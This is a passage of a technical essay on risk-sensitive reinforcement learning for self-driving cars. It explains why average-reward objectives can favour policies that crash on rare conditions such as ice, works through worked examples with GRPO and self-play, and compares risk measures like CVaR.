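# Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning for driving, and the case for safety on every road

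## Driving policies, rewards and road conditions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a score for the result, and gradually favours actions that bring higher scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a decade of fast-growing work that applies the method to cars, where the program decides when to brake, when to pull out and how fast to take a bend. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the behaviour with the highest average score. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning gives extra weight to bad outcomes, because a program can score well on average and still crash on ice, at night or in dense traffic. For driving, the underlying question is whether a car's software should aim for the best average over all roads or for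 safety on each of them.

A driving policy is the function that maps what a car senses to what it does next. In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) used the term for a car's ability to form long-term driving strategies. They distinguished it from sensing, which means working out where the lanes, kerbs, signs and other road users are. They considered sensing well understood and policy harder. Nobody can write a rule for every situation on the road, and a car that allows for every odd thing another driver might do will hold up traffic.

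### Driving as a decision process

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which breaks a drive into steps and describes each step by a state, an action, a reward and a transition to the next state. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) describes a small example in which a truck 12 metres long approaches a crossroads where it must give way, and obstacles hide some of the crossing traffic. The state is the position, speed and heading of every vehicle. The action, chosen once a second, is to stop, cruise or go, and a simpler controller turns that choice into braking or acceleration. The transition is the rule that leads from one state and action to the next state. A traffic simulator supplies this rule, moving the cars along and adding new ones at random, and the learning program has no access to it. The reward is 10 points for getting across, −10 for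 a collision, −10 for passing too close to another vehicle, and zero for every other step.

The return is the total reward over one drive (an "episode" in the technical literature). Most researchers discount later rewards, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Hoel and colleagues set γ to 0.95. They include no explicit reward or penalty for time, but discounting reduces the value of a delayed crossing. The 10 points for crossing count for about 4.6 after 15 seconds and about 2.1 after 30.

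Designers choose the weights in a reward function, and so set the trade-off between speed and safety. For a roundabout task, *An Uncertainty-Weighted Decision Transformer for Navigation in Dense, Complex Driving Scenarios* (2025) uses a weight of −1 for a collision, 0.2 for speed and −0.05 for a lane change, then rescales the sum to run from 0 to 1. Before rescaling, five time steps at top speed offset one collision.

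Other researchers use finer controls than the truck's three options. In *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the typical action combines acceleration with a steering angle. Nearly all these models make the "Markov" assumption, that the present state and action fix the odds of every possible next state, regardless of earlier history. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubted that this holds in traffic, because the next state depends on what other people do. A driver who has waited a minute for a gap may well behave differently from one who has just pulled up, even if both cars have the same position and speed. One remedy is the partially observable version of the model, in which the car receives only an incomplete, noisy observation of the true state. Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues use this version for junctions without traffic lights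 in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026).

### How a policy learns

A modern driving policy is usually a neural network with a long list of adjustable parameters, written θ. In state s it gives each possible action a some probability, π_θ(a|s), and training means changing θ so that the average return J goes up. Policy-gradient methods do this with a formula that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state as follows:

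$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, R \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big]$$

The term inside the sum is the direction in which a small change to the parameters would make the action taken at step t more likely in that state. R is the return of the whole drive, and it sets how far to move the parameters. 𝔼 is the average over many drives. The program runs a batch of drives, and after each one it adjusts the network towards the actions it took, strongly if the return was high, and away from them if the return was negative. This doesn't require the transition rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues noted that the formula also holds without the Markov assumption. They called this observation modest, but it is convenient for traffic.

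The method assigns credit crudely. If a drive ends well, every action in it becomes more likely, including a reckless overtake that happened to succeed. These errors average out eventually, but that can take a very large number of drives. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline from R. Suppose two drives return 9 and 7. Without a baseline, the method reinforces the actions in both drives. With a baseline of 8, it makes the actions in the first drive more likely and those in the second less likely. Subtracting the baseline does not bias the result as long as the baseline does not depend on the action chosen at that step, because the adjustments it adds then cancel out on average.

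A better baseline is a critic, a second learned function that estimates the future return from the current state. Training adjusts the policy's parameters according to whether the actual return from that state is higher or lower than the critic's estimate. Driving slowly and carefully across an icy bridge may earn a poor return compared with driving on a summer motorway, but training still reinforces it if the return exceeds the critic's estimate for icy bridges. Methods that pair a policy with a critic are called actor-critic methods, and Li and colleagues name two of them, PPO and SAC, as dominant in recent driving research.

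Most of this learning happens in simulators. Hoel and colleagues trained their truck with a different family of methods, value-based ones, which learn the expected return of each action and then pick the best. The training ran for 3 million one-second steps, or about 35 days of non-stop driving, for a single crossroads.

### The road as something drawn before the drive

Positions and speeds change from second to second, but the surface, weather, light, road layout and traffic density stay the same for all or nearly all of a drive. These make up the road condition, which alters the transition rule. For example, the friction coefficient μ, the ratio of the greatest braking or cornering force to the car's weight, is roughly 0.8 on dry asphalt and 0.1 on ice. A car that brakes from 15 metres per second as hard as the grip allows stops in about 14 metres on dry asphalt and about 115 metres on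 ice, even though the starting state and the action are the same.

Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) formalised this situation in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, though they had websites in mind, where a visitor's age and location do not change during a visit. In their model, the environment sets a "context" at the start of each episode, which determines which of a family of decision processes applies. These processes share the same states and actions but may differ in their transitions and rewards. Hallak and colleagues argued that including the context in the state instead would produce separate chains of states with no passage between them (steering cannot turn a dry road into an icy one), and that the larger model would generalise less well.

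*Transfer Reinforcement Learning under Unobserved Contextual Information* (2020) gives lighting and wind as examples of the same idea in robotics. For driving, *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) starts each episode from a library of traffic scenarios and defines a separate expected return for the policy in each scenario. A policy therefore has one score per road condition, and the standard goal combines these scores into a single number. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) states this goal in its usual form. A context and a starting state are drawn for each episode, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return averaged across contexts. The more often a condition is drawn, the more it counts toward that average.

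"Context" and "task" mean the same variable, but researchers differ on whether the car knows its value. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) reserves "contextual" for problems where the learner knows the current task, while Hallak and colleagues used it mainly for problems where the task is hidden.

### What the car can observe and what it must infer

Whether a car can detect road conditions matters a good deal in practice. A camera can pick up rain, darkness and a queue of lorries, but grip is harder to measure. Oeltjen, Sobolewski and colleagues (2025), in *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing*, explain that standard on-board sensors cannot measure the friction coefficient directly, and that the specialised sensors which can are too costly and awkward to fit for widespread use. Software therefore has to estimate friction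 indirectly. It can classify the surface from its look or sound, which gives only a coarse estimate, or it can work backwards from how the car responds to braking and steering. The second approach tends to be more accurate but usually relies on a model of the vehicle and tyres whose parameters change over time.

Ojala (2026), in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, notes that a car can generally measure the available friction only when its tyres are close to losing their grip. Gentle driving uses a small part of that grip, and the measurements look much the same whether or not the rest is there. Ojala proposes processing recorded drives afterwards to find where tyres slipped, then building a friction map that connected cars could share, so that the next car has an estimate before it arrives. He has validated the method in simulation.

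*When to ASK* (2026) notes that in contextual problems, two different contexts can produce the same observation. Wet asphalt and a thin film of ice, for example, can look alike to a camera, and a policy that reacts only to the current observation must then treat them alike. Greenberg and colleagues work in meta-reinforcement learning, which trains one policy to adapt to an unknown task from its own recent experience. They give the policy a second input, the history of states, actions and rewards so far, from which it can estimate which task it is in. In one of their test problems, an agent crosses a bridge open to wind and rain. Rain makes the floor slippery and adds random error to each movement, but the agent receives no report of the weather, so it has to infer the slipperiness from the results of its own steps.

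### The "any road profile" statement

Greenberg and colleagues write that "an agent should drive safely at *any* road profile", and accept that this would mean more caution than necessary on some roads. They illustrate this with a grid of driving tasks, plotting weather against traffic density, and compare the returns of two policies in each cell. One policy has the higher average return, but they prefer the other for driving, as it earns higher returns in the high-risk cells. They add that the discrete cells are only for display, since real weather and traffic vary continuously.

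The grid is a drawing and contains no measurements. The paper's experiments involve the slippery bridge, simulated running and walking bodies, and a curve-fitting exercise, but no cars. The sentence about road profiles is meant to motivate the mathematics, and it is stronger than the mathematics supports. The paper optimises an average over the worst fraction of tasks (the conditional value at risk, or CVaR), which guarantees nothing about any single road. Still, the sentence is an unusually plain statement of what people might want from a driving policy, including the trade-off involved.

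In the 2023 paper, "road profile" means the kind of road together with its conditions. Suspension engineers use the same term for the curve of the road surface's height, bumps included. Sayers and Karamihas (1998) wrote a manual on measuring it, *The Little Book of Profiling*. The international standard ISO 8608 sorts such profiles into roughness classes, which *Scenario-driven optimization of passive vehicle suspensions* (2026) uses to generate test roads. Reinforcement learning papers can use the engineering sense too. In *Digital Twin-based Control Co-Design of Full Vehicle Active Suspensions* (2025), the "road profile" is a height map, two kilometres square, for training a suspension controller. A policy that copes with every profile in this sense gives a smooth ride, but it may not be able to handle ice.

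### Chance and ignorance

A driving policy can be unsure of the outcome for two reasons. The first is chance, or aleatoric uncertainty. When Hoel's truck nears the hidden part of the crossroads, a car may or may not be coming, and further training will not settle which. The second is lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty, which arises when the policy has never encountered a speeding driver, an accident scene or a certain surface. More data would help in these cases. Abouelazm and colleagues make the same distinction, using unseen vehicles at a blocked junction as an example of the first kind and uncommon road layouts as an example of the second.

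A wide spread in the returns that the policy predicts for one action indicates uncertainty due to chance. To measure uncertainty due to ignorance, Hoel and colleagues trained ten networks, each on a different random share of the experience, and checked how much they disagreed. The networks tend to agree on situations similar to many in their training and disagree on unfamiliar ones.

They then tested the idea on traffic unlike any in training. During training, the crossing cars had a desired speed of at most 15 metres per second. In the test they raised that limit step by step to 25, and started the truck close to the junction with a clear view so that hidden cars could not affect the result. With no check on disagreement between the networks, collisions rose significantly as the traffic got faster. A strict check made the truck stop before the junction whenever the networks disagreed too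 much and there was still room to brake. With it, collisions fell almost to zero, but more runs hit the time limit before the truck had crossed. The simulated cars ignored the truck completely, which inflates the crash counts, and the test varied only the traffic's speed. But it does separate the effect of unfamiliar traffic from that of hidden cars, because the truck had a clear view and still crashed when traffic was faster than its training had covered.

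Training covers some road conditions and omits others. If it included icy roads, then whether tonight's road is icy is a matter of chance when the car sets off, and the car's sensors can reduce that uncertainty during the drive by measuring how the tyres respond. If training never included ice, the history of the drive may reveal that something is wrong, but the policy has not been trained to respond. The returns collected in training include no drives on ice, so neither their average nor the worst of them accounts for that surface.

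## Why average reward is a poor guide to safe driving

A program that maximises its average return can drive dangerously for two reasons. Accidents may be so rare that the training drives rarely include one, or a dangerous road may account for so few drives that slightly better results on ordinary roads outweigh terrible results there. More data helps with the first problem but not the second, because the dangerous road still makes up a small share of the average.

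### Accidents too rare to learn from

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use overtaking to explain the problem posed by rare accidents. An accident-free attempt earns a return between −1 and 1, depending on whether the car gets past and how smoothly. An accident earns −r. If accidents happen with probability p, they lower the average return by p·r. When that product is tiny, the program may score higher by driving recklessly, because the gain from completing more overtakes outweighs the loss from occasional crashes. The penalty r therefore has to exceed 1/p, preferably by a wide margin.

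A penalty of that size makes the return extremely noisy. Their lemma puts a lower limit on its variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}[R] \;\ge\; p r^2 - (p r + 1 - p)^2$$

If an accident has probability p and penalty r, the variance of the return is close to p·r² once r reaches 1/p. Suppose the chance of an accident is one in a million and the penalty is one million. The expected penalty is then 1, about the difference between a perfect overtake and a mediocre one. The variance is about a million, so the standard deviation is about 1,000, while accident-free returns differ by at most 2. Estimating the policy's average return to within 0.1 would take about 100 million drives.

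Rare accidents also make the policy gradient noisy, because it multiplies each drive's adjustment by that drive's return. Suppose the program updates its network after every 10,000 drives. About 99 batches in 100 contain no accident, and those batches push the network towards whatever completes the most overtakes. The remaining batch typically contains a single crash, with a return of −1,000,000. That crash lowers the batch's average return by 100, although accidents lower the true average by only 1. It also pushes the network strongly away from every action in that drive, including the harmless ones. These errors cancel over enough batches, but the program updates its network after each one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that variance this high slows learning and can lead to bad policies.

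"Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving" argues that subtracting a baseline doesn't fix the problem, because the program would have to estimate the baseline from the same drives, and that estimate would be just as unstable. However large the penalty for an accident, if each drive has probability p of an accident, it takes 1/p drives on average to see one. The paper considers a probability of one in a billion and concludes that safety should come from fixed constraints outside the learned part of the system.

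The lemma assumes only that the policy stays fixed, every accident earns exactly −r, and every other drive earns between −1 and 1. It does not need the Markov assumption. But it is useful only for large penalties. With p at one in a million and r at 100, the formula gives a negative lower bound, which rules nothing out because variance is never negative. The lemma also concerns the variance of the return. It is plausible that the gradient must be at least as hard to estimate, but the lemma does not prove this.

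The argument is weaker in real training, partly because the accident rate p depends on the policy. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that its simulated drivers behave randomly at first and crash often. The rarity of accidents becomes a problem once the policy is already good. The same paper cites human crash rates of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km across the United States, and as many as one per 24,800 km in San Francisco. For 10 km drives, that is one crash in 80,000 drives and one in 2,480. An accident rate of one in a million drives would make the car about twelve times safer than the American average.

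Designers can also reward more than the absence of crashes. Hoel's truck lost points for near misses as well as collisions. Near misses are much more common, so a program can learn a good deal about safe gaps without waiting for an accident. They are a weaker guide to other dangers, since a car that slides off an icy bend on an empty road may have had no near misses beforehand.

### A dangerous road in a good average

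The average can also mislead when every return is known exactly. Take an invented example with three road conditions and two policies:

| Road | Share of drives | Return of policy A | Return of policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 10 | 9 |
| Wet | 9% | 8 | 8 |
| Icy | 1% | −40 | 5 |
| **Average** | | **9.32** | **8.87** |

Policy A has the higher average reward, though few people would want to ride with it on ice. It scores one point more than the alternative on each dry drive and 45 points less on each icy one. Dry drives outnumber icy ones by 90 to 1 here, and A stays ahead on average at any ratio above 45 to 1.

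In this example, a batch of 10,000 drives would include about 100 icy ones, enough for a decent estimate of how badly A does on them. Collecting ten times as many drives would only confirm that A has the higher average.

The ranking also depends on the weather where the car drives. If ice made up 2% of drives and dry roads 89%, A would average 8.82 and B 8.83. B would then rank higher, even though neither policy had changed its behaviour on any road.

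A car need not choose between A and B if it can drive like A on dry roads and like B on ice. This combined policy would return 10, 8 and 5, for an average of 9.77, which beats both. If the car can tell which road it is on, and the network is flexible enough, maximising the average and maximising the return on each road lead to the same policy. The problem with average reward is therefore limited to two cases. In the first, the car cannot tell the roads apart in time. Without a reliable measure of grip, a car approaching an icy bend may have to pick one speed for both ice and dry asphalt, and maximising the average favours the speed that suits dry asphalt. In the second, the better policy exists but training has not found it. Only one drive in a hundred gives the network any training on ice, and a designer who watches the average will see little reason to keep training, because going from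 A to the combined policy raises it by less than half a point.

Averages over test scenarios hide differences in the same way. Gao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *SteerVLA*, tested a driving model on a simulator benchmark of 220 scenarios and reported separate results for 11 unusual ones, such as construction zones and blocked junctions. Their model beat its strongest rival by 4.77 points overall. That figure alone doesn't show that the model won by 8.04 points on the unusual scenarios and did worse than the same rival at merging. They trained the model to imitate recorded drives, without reinforcement learning, so the example applies only to evaluation.

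### What recent driving models optimise

Many recent driving systems start from a vision-language model, a large network trained on images and text, and adapt it to produce a path for the car. Researchers first train it to imitate recorded human driving, then fine-tune it with reinforcement learning. *DriveStack-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this method with 102,000 training samples from real drives.

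For the second stage they use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method that other researchers developed for teaching language models mathematics. GRPO has no critic. The model proposes several paths for the same scene, three in this case, and the group's own average serves as the baseline. *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) gives the standard formula for the "advantage" of path k, the number that decides how strongly training reinforces it:

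$$\hat{A}_k = \frac{r_k - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}$$

DriveStack-VLA gives each path a single reward, which is the mean of three scores (avoiding collisions, keeping a safe time to collision and staying on the drivable surface) plus 0.2 times a score for well-formed output. A perfect path earns 1.2. A path that hits another car fails the first two checks but still earns about 0.53 if it stays on the road and its output is well formed.

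Wang and colleagues do not print their advantage formula. If they use the standard one, the division by the standard deviation has an odd effect on dangerous scenes:

| Scene | Rewards of the three paths | Reward minus group mean | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One path leaves too small a margin | 1.20, 1.20, 0.87 | 0.11, 0.11, −0.22 | 0.71, 0.71, −1.41 |
| One path hits a car | 1.20, 1.20, 0.53 | 0.22, 0.22, −0.44 | 0.71, 0.71, −1.41 |
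| All three paths hit a car | 0.53, 0.53, 0.53 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Before the division, the crash has twice as much influence on the network's update as the thin margin, but afterwards the two have equal influence. The problem is worse in the bottom row, where every proposed path crashes in the same way. No path is better than the group's average, so the model learns nothing about driving from the scene. Removing the division would not fix this, because it results from subtracting the group mean. A policy that slid off the road on every attempt at an icy bend would learn nothing from that bend until one attempt went better.

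*Plan-R1* (Tang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that the division does harm in practice. Its reward is designed to give safety absolute priority. A step in which the car collides or leaves the drivable area earns zero, and any other step earns a weighted sum of scores for time to collision, comfort, speed and progress. After the imitation stage, nearly 80% of the groups of paths contained no safety violation, and the paths in those groups differed only in less important qualities such as comfort.

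Suppose, for illustration, that the rewards in a safe group average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05. In an unsafe group, a fifth of the rewards fall to zero, and the standard deviation rises to about 0.36. Dividing by each group's own standard deviation multiplies the differences within the safe group by 20 and those within the unsafe group by less than 3. The unsafe scene began with about seven times the spread, but after the division it has no more influence than a scene in which one path was slightly bumpier than another, and there are far more safe scenes than unsafe ones.

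Tang and colleagues then compared three versions of their planner in simulation, scoring each from 0 to 100:

| Training | Overall score | Collision avoidance | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 85.61 | 94.83 | 91.64 |
| With standard GRPO | 88.65 | 93.87 | 94.11 |
| With a fixed divisor | 91.23 | 97.32 | 91.94 |

Standard GRPO raised the overall score by three points but made the planner slightly worse at avoiding collisions. Replacing each group's standard deviation with one constant for all groups improved both. The drop in collision avoidance is only about one point, and the comparison has no error bars, so the drop is weak evidence on its own. The gap of 3.45 points between the two reinforcement learning versions is more persuasive, and it has an algebraic explanation.

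*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) reports that the division speeds up learning on mathematics problems when the variance of the reward differs from one problem to the next. But answers to those problems are either right or wrong, so the size of the reward carries no further information. In driving, designers use the size of the reward to express that a collision matters more than a jolt, and the division removes much of that information. The two findings are compatible, and anyone who brings the method over from language models should check whether the size of the reward carries information in their task.

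Even with a fixed divisor, the objective is still an average over scenes, so each type of road counts in proportion to its share of the recordings. DriveStack-VLA scores 91.0 overall on its standard test and 34.9 on a harder test with artificially generated scenes unlike those in training. The tests follow different procedures, so the gap between these scores does not measure a decline, but systems can still be compared within the harder test. There, DriveStack-VLA beats an older system, DiffusionDrive, by 34.9 to 24.2. In that test's second, more difficult stage, however, DiffusionDrive has a slightly better collision score, 82.1 against 81.0.

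Some rewards contain no direct measure of safety. In *Learning Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) also fine-tune with GRPO, using eight candidates per scene. Their reward has five terms, covering output format, a short-term prediction, the validity of a generated image, the choice of manoeuvre and the accuracy of the path. None is a collision penalty. The researchers measure collisions afterwards and find low rates, but the model learns to avoid crashes only to the extent that the recorded drivers did.

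### What self-play averages over

Self-play scales up training by placing a policy in simulated traffic made up of copies of itself, so it needs few or no recordings of human driving. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, one shared policy controls up to 64 road users in each scenario and learns through PPO, an actor-critic method that maximises an average return. In self-play, that average covers the simulator's maps and starting positions, all the vehicles the policy controls, and the traffic the policy itself creates.

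According to *TerraZero* (2026), when a policy trains in traffic made up of copies of itself, the traffic improves as the policy does, so the interactions get harder without anyone having to design them. But copies that have learned to drive well stop making the mistakes of bad drivers, so the average reward no longer accounts for those mistakes. Designers can counter this by giving the simulated drivers different reward weights, so that some are more aggressive than others. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) confirms that varying the weights produces the intended variety of behaviour.

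The best-known result comes from Gigaflow, a self-play system whose developers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, counting both collisions and departures from the road. That is nearly four times the distance between police-reported crashes in the United States, although the two figures count different events and Gigaflow's policy was driving among copies of itself. According to *TerraZero*, Gigaflow combined self-play with domain randomisation, which means randomly changing the simulator's settings between episodes, but it used only synthetic maps and gave all road users the same dynamics. Because Gigaflow's figure is an average over that simulated world, a policy could reach it and still have a serious weakness in some condition that the simulator seldom or never produced. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes an attempt to reproduce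 Gigaflow's results that fell short. The researchers hope eventually to deploy a policy in Tartu, Estonia, where ice is common in winter.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) shows how much the choice of training roads matters. It varied the number of maps used in self-play, then tested the resulting policies among simulated cars that follow fixed rules. Without any human data, a policy trained on 10 maps caused a collision in 42.8% of test runs. The rate fell to 5.8% with 1,000 maps and 3.2% with 10,000. Training on 50,000 maps raised the overall score again, but the at-fault collision rate was 3.8%, which is within the margin of error of the 10,000-map result. These maps differ in layout, though, and the experiment does not test whether varying grip or visibility would help as much.

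Fast simulators weaken the sampling part of the rare-accident argument, because they can run the million drives per accident that would be impossible on public roads. But simulated training can still include very few accidents. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) notes that self-play reinforcement learning takes billions of steps to match or surpass human performance. At ten steps per second and an average speed of 10 metres per second, a billion steps cover a million kilometres. A policy as safe as the average American driver would have one or two police-reportable crashes in that distance, across all road conditions. If 1% of the distance were on ice, the policy would drive 10,000 km on it, which is plenty for learning to steer on it but very little for learning from serious accidents on ice.

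### Would a larger crash penalty solve it?

The objection that the designers have set the crash penalty too low is partly right. If people care about crashes on ice, the reward should reflect that, and a large enough penalty will make the average favour the safer of any two policies that differ in how often they crash. In the three-road example, policy A's return on ice presumably includes some penalty for crashing. If a stiffer penalty lowered that return from −40 to below −85, B would have the higher average.

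However, the penalty must grow as the dangerous condition becomes rarer. If ice made up 0.1% of drives instead of 1%, with dry roads making up the difference, A's return on ice would have to fall below about −900 before B had the higher average return. This brings back the variance problem, because when the penalty grows in proportion to 1/p, so does the variance. The correction that keeps ordinary roads from outweighing the icy one therefore makes the gradient noisier.

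With standard GRPO, a larger crash penalty may have no effect. If one of three paths crashes and the other two are equally good, the crash receives an advantage of −1.41 whether the penalty is one point or a million, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which grows in proportion to the penalty. Tang and colleagues had already given collisions priority over everything else in their reward, but standard GRPO still lowered the collision score.

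If a penalty outweighs everything else in the reward, the planner has no incentive to drive. Tang and colleagues tested something close to this extreme when they left the progress term out of their reward. The collision score improved from 97.32 to 97.70, but the progress score fell from 91.94 to 68.95 because the planner tended to stand still or drive far too cautiously. Greenberg and colleagues were willing to accept more caution than necessary on some roads, but a car still has to make progress to be useful.

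Designers may find a penalty in between that works for a single region with well-known weather, but it would not carry over to other places. Making B the better policy takes a penalty roughly ten times larger where 0.1% of drives are icy than where 1% are, even though a crash on ice does the same damage in both.

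## Measuring risk across roads and within a drive

Raising the crash penalty changes the returns, but policies are still scored by their average return. Designers can instead keep the returns as they are and replace the average with another risk measure, a rule that turns a distribution of returns into one score. If they apply it to the average return on each road, it penalises policies that do badly in some conditions. If they apply it to the returns from individual drives, it also penalises policies that usually do well on a road but occasionally crash there.

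### Alternatives to the average

Much of the literature on risk measures works with costs, which should be low. The formulas here are for returns, which should be high. One common choice subtracts the variance from the mean:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}[R]$$

The number λ sets how heavily spread counts against a policy. Variance ignores the direction of the spread, so an unusually good drive can lower the score as much as an unusually bad one. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) gives an example with two controllers and four equally likely disturbances. The first controller's costs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second's are 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first does better under one disturbance and equally well under the other three. But because these are costs, the variance is added to the mean, and with λ at 1 the total is 3.75 for the first controller and 3.4375 for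 the second, so the robot picks the second.

The same thing happens in the three-road example. The combined policy beats policy B by a point on dry roads and equals it elsewhere, but that extra point widens the spread. Once λ exceeds about 2.8, B gets the higher score.

The entropic measure, also called exponential, avoids this fault:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big], \qquad \beta < 0$$

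Because β is negative, the exponential is largest for low returns, and those returns dominate the average inside the logarithm. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019) explain in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* that, for β close to zero, the measure is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance. The measure accounts for every outcome, and a policy that improves on one road without getting worse on another always scores higher. Its drawback is that the score depends on the units of the reward. With β at −0.1, policy A scores 0.86 in the three-road example. If the designers multiply every reward by ten and leave β unchanged, A's score, converted back to the original units, falls to −35.4.

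The worst-case measure is the lowest possible return, min R. It ignores probabilities, so a crash that happens once in a billion drives counts as much as one that happens every day. Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car built never to crash "would never leave the garage".

The last two measures use quantiles. The value at risk (VaR) at level α is the return that marks off the worst fraction α of cases, and the conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average within that fraction:

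$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R) = \min\{z : P(R \le z) \ge \alpha\}, \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(R)\,du$$

VaR doesn't measure how bad outcomes are beyond its threshold. According to Majumdar and Pavone, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision changed its guidelines in 2014 so that banks would assess market risk with CVaR instead of VaR. Finance often quotes the level as 1 − α, so a "95% CVaR" in finance is CVaR at α = 5% here.

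Take each entry in the three-road table as that road's average return, and set α to 10%. Ice makes up 1% of drives and wet roads 9%, so the worst tenth consists of exactly these two. Policy A scores (1 × (−40) + 9 × 8)/10 = 3.2, and policy B scores (1 × 5 + 9 × 8)/10 = 7.7. The preference for A under the plain average reverses. The other measures give these scores:

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
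|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.32 | 8.87 |
| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | 6.83 | 8.85 |
| Entropic, β = −0.1 | 0.86 | 8.86 |
| VaR, α = 10% | 8 | 8 |
| CVaR, α = 10% | 3.2 | 7.7 |
| Worst case | −40 | 5 |

VaR rates the policies as equal because both return 8 at the edge of the worst tenth of drives, and VaR does not use their returns on ice. CVaR ranks B higher at every α below 55%, so in this example the choice of α hardly affects the ranking, though it changes the scores a good deal. At α = 5%, the worst twentieth contains all the icy drives and fewer than half of the wet ones, and A's CVaR falls to −1.6 while B's is still 7.4.

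CVaR counts only the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 10% the dry roads don't count, so the combined policy and B both score 7.7, although the combined policy is better on nine drives out of ten. Rigter (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, showed that several policies can share the best possible CVaR, and proposed choosing the one with the highest mean. Another option is to mix risk levels. Half the mean plus half the CVaR gives 8.29 for B and 8.74 for the combined policy. Majumdar and Pavone list six conditions that they think any sensible measure of a robot's risk should meet, and cite a theorem that the measures meeting all six are exactly the weighted averages of CVaR at different levels. The mean (α = 1) and the worst case (α approaching 0) are the extremes of this family.

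### CVaR as insurance against a wrong forecast

There is a second way to define CVaR, which is useful when nobody knows exactly how often each kind of road will occur:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \min_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}[\xi R], \qquad 0 \le \xi \le \frac{1}{\alpha}, \quad \mathbb{E}[\xi] = 1$$

Here ξ is a factor that multiplies the probability of each case. An imaginary opponent chooses the factors to make the average return as low as possible, but it cannot make any case more than 1/α times as likely as before, and the new probabilities must still add up to one.

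With α at 10%, the opponent can make each road condition at most ten times as likely. It first raises ice from 1% of drives to 10%, then wet roads from 9% to 90%, which leaves no dry roads. Under these odds, policy A's average is 0.1 × (−40) + 0.9 × 8 = 3.2, the same as its CVaR, and policy B's is 7.7.

In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) extended this known identity to sequences of decisions. The opponent can change the odds at every step of a drive, but the factors by which it multiplies them must not have a product above 1/α over any one drive. At α = 1% the limit is 100, so the opponent could make a single skid 100 times as likely, or each of two successive skids ten times as likely. They proved that a policy's average outcome under the worst such changes equals its CVaR under the original odds. A policy that guards against bad luck therefore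 also guards, to a known degree, against errors in the model of the world.

For driving, this means a policy with a good CVaR stays good if icy roads are more common than the designers assumed. Suppose a hard winter brings 10% ice, 30% wet roads and 60% dry ones. Policy B then averages 8.3, while policy A averages 4.4, down from 9.32. B's average cannot fall below 7.7 because no condition is more than ten times as common as the designers assumed. The same limit applies if the car moves to a region with different weather, as long as that condition still holds.

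The protection has limits. If ice reaches 20% of drives, the factor is 20, and only a CVaR at α = 5% or lower gives a guarantee. A condition with zero probability in the model stays at zero whatever the factor, so the guarantee doesn't cover a surface that the designers left out. It also assumes that the modeled return on ice is correct. If the simulator's ice has more grip than real ice, changing how often it appears will not correct the error. Finally, the guarantee applies to the average over the new mix of roads, which can be acceptable even if the average on one of them is terrible.

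### Risk across roads and risk within a road

So far each road has had a single number, its average return. But returns also vary between drives on the same road, because of hidden cars, other drivers' mistakes and patches of poor grip. The variance of the return over all drives splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}[R] = \mathrm{Var}_\tau\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid\tau]\big) + \mathbb{E}_\tau\big(\mathrm{Var}[R\mid\tau]\big)$$

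The symbol τ stands for the road condition. The first term is risk across roads, the spread of the policy's average return from one condition to another. The second is risk within a road, the spread over repeated drives in the same condition. CVaR has no such tidy split, and designers who use it have to choose between two objectives:

$$\text{over roads: } \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid\tau]\big), \qquad \text{over single drives: } \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)$$

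Greenberg and colleagues (2023) use CVaR over roads. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022) use it over single drives. They also draw a condition before each drive, such as the hour of the day, but they rank the drives by their individual returns.

Two invented cases show what each objective can miss. Both keep the earlier shares of 90% dry, 9% wet and 1% icy roads.

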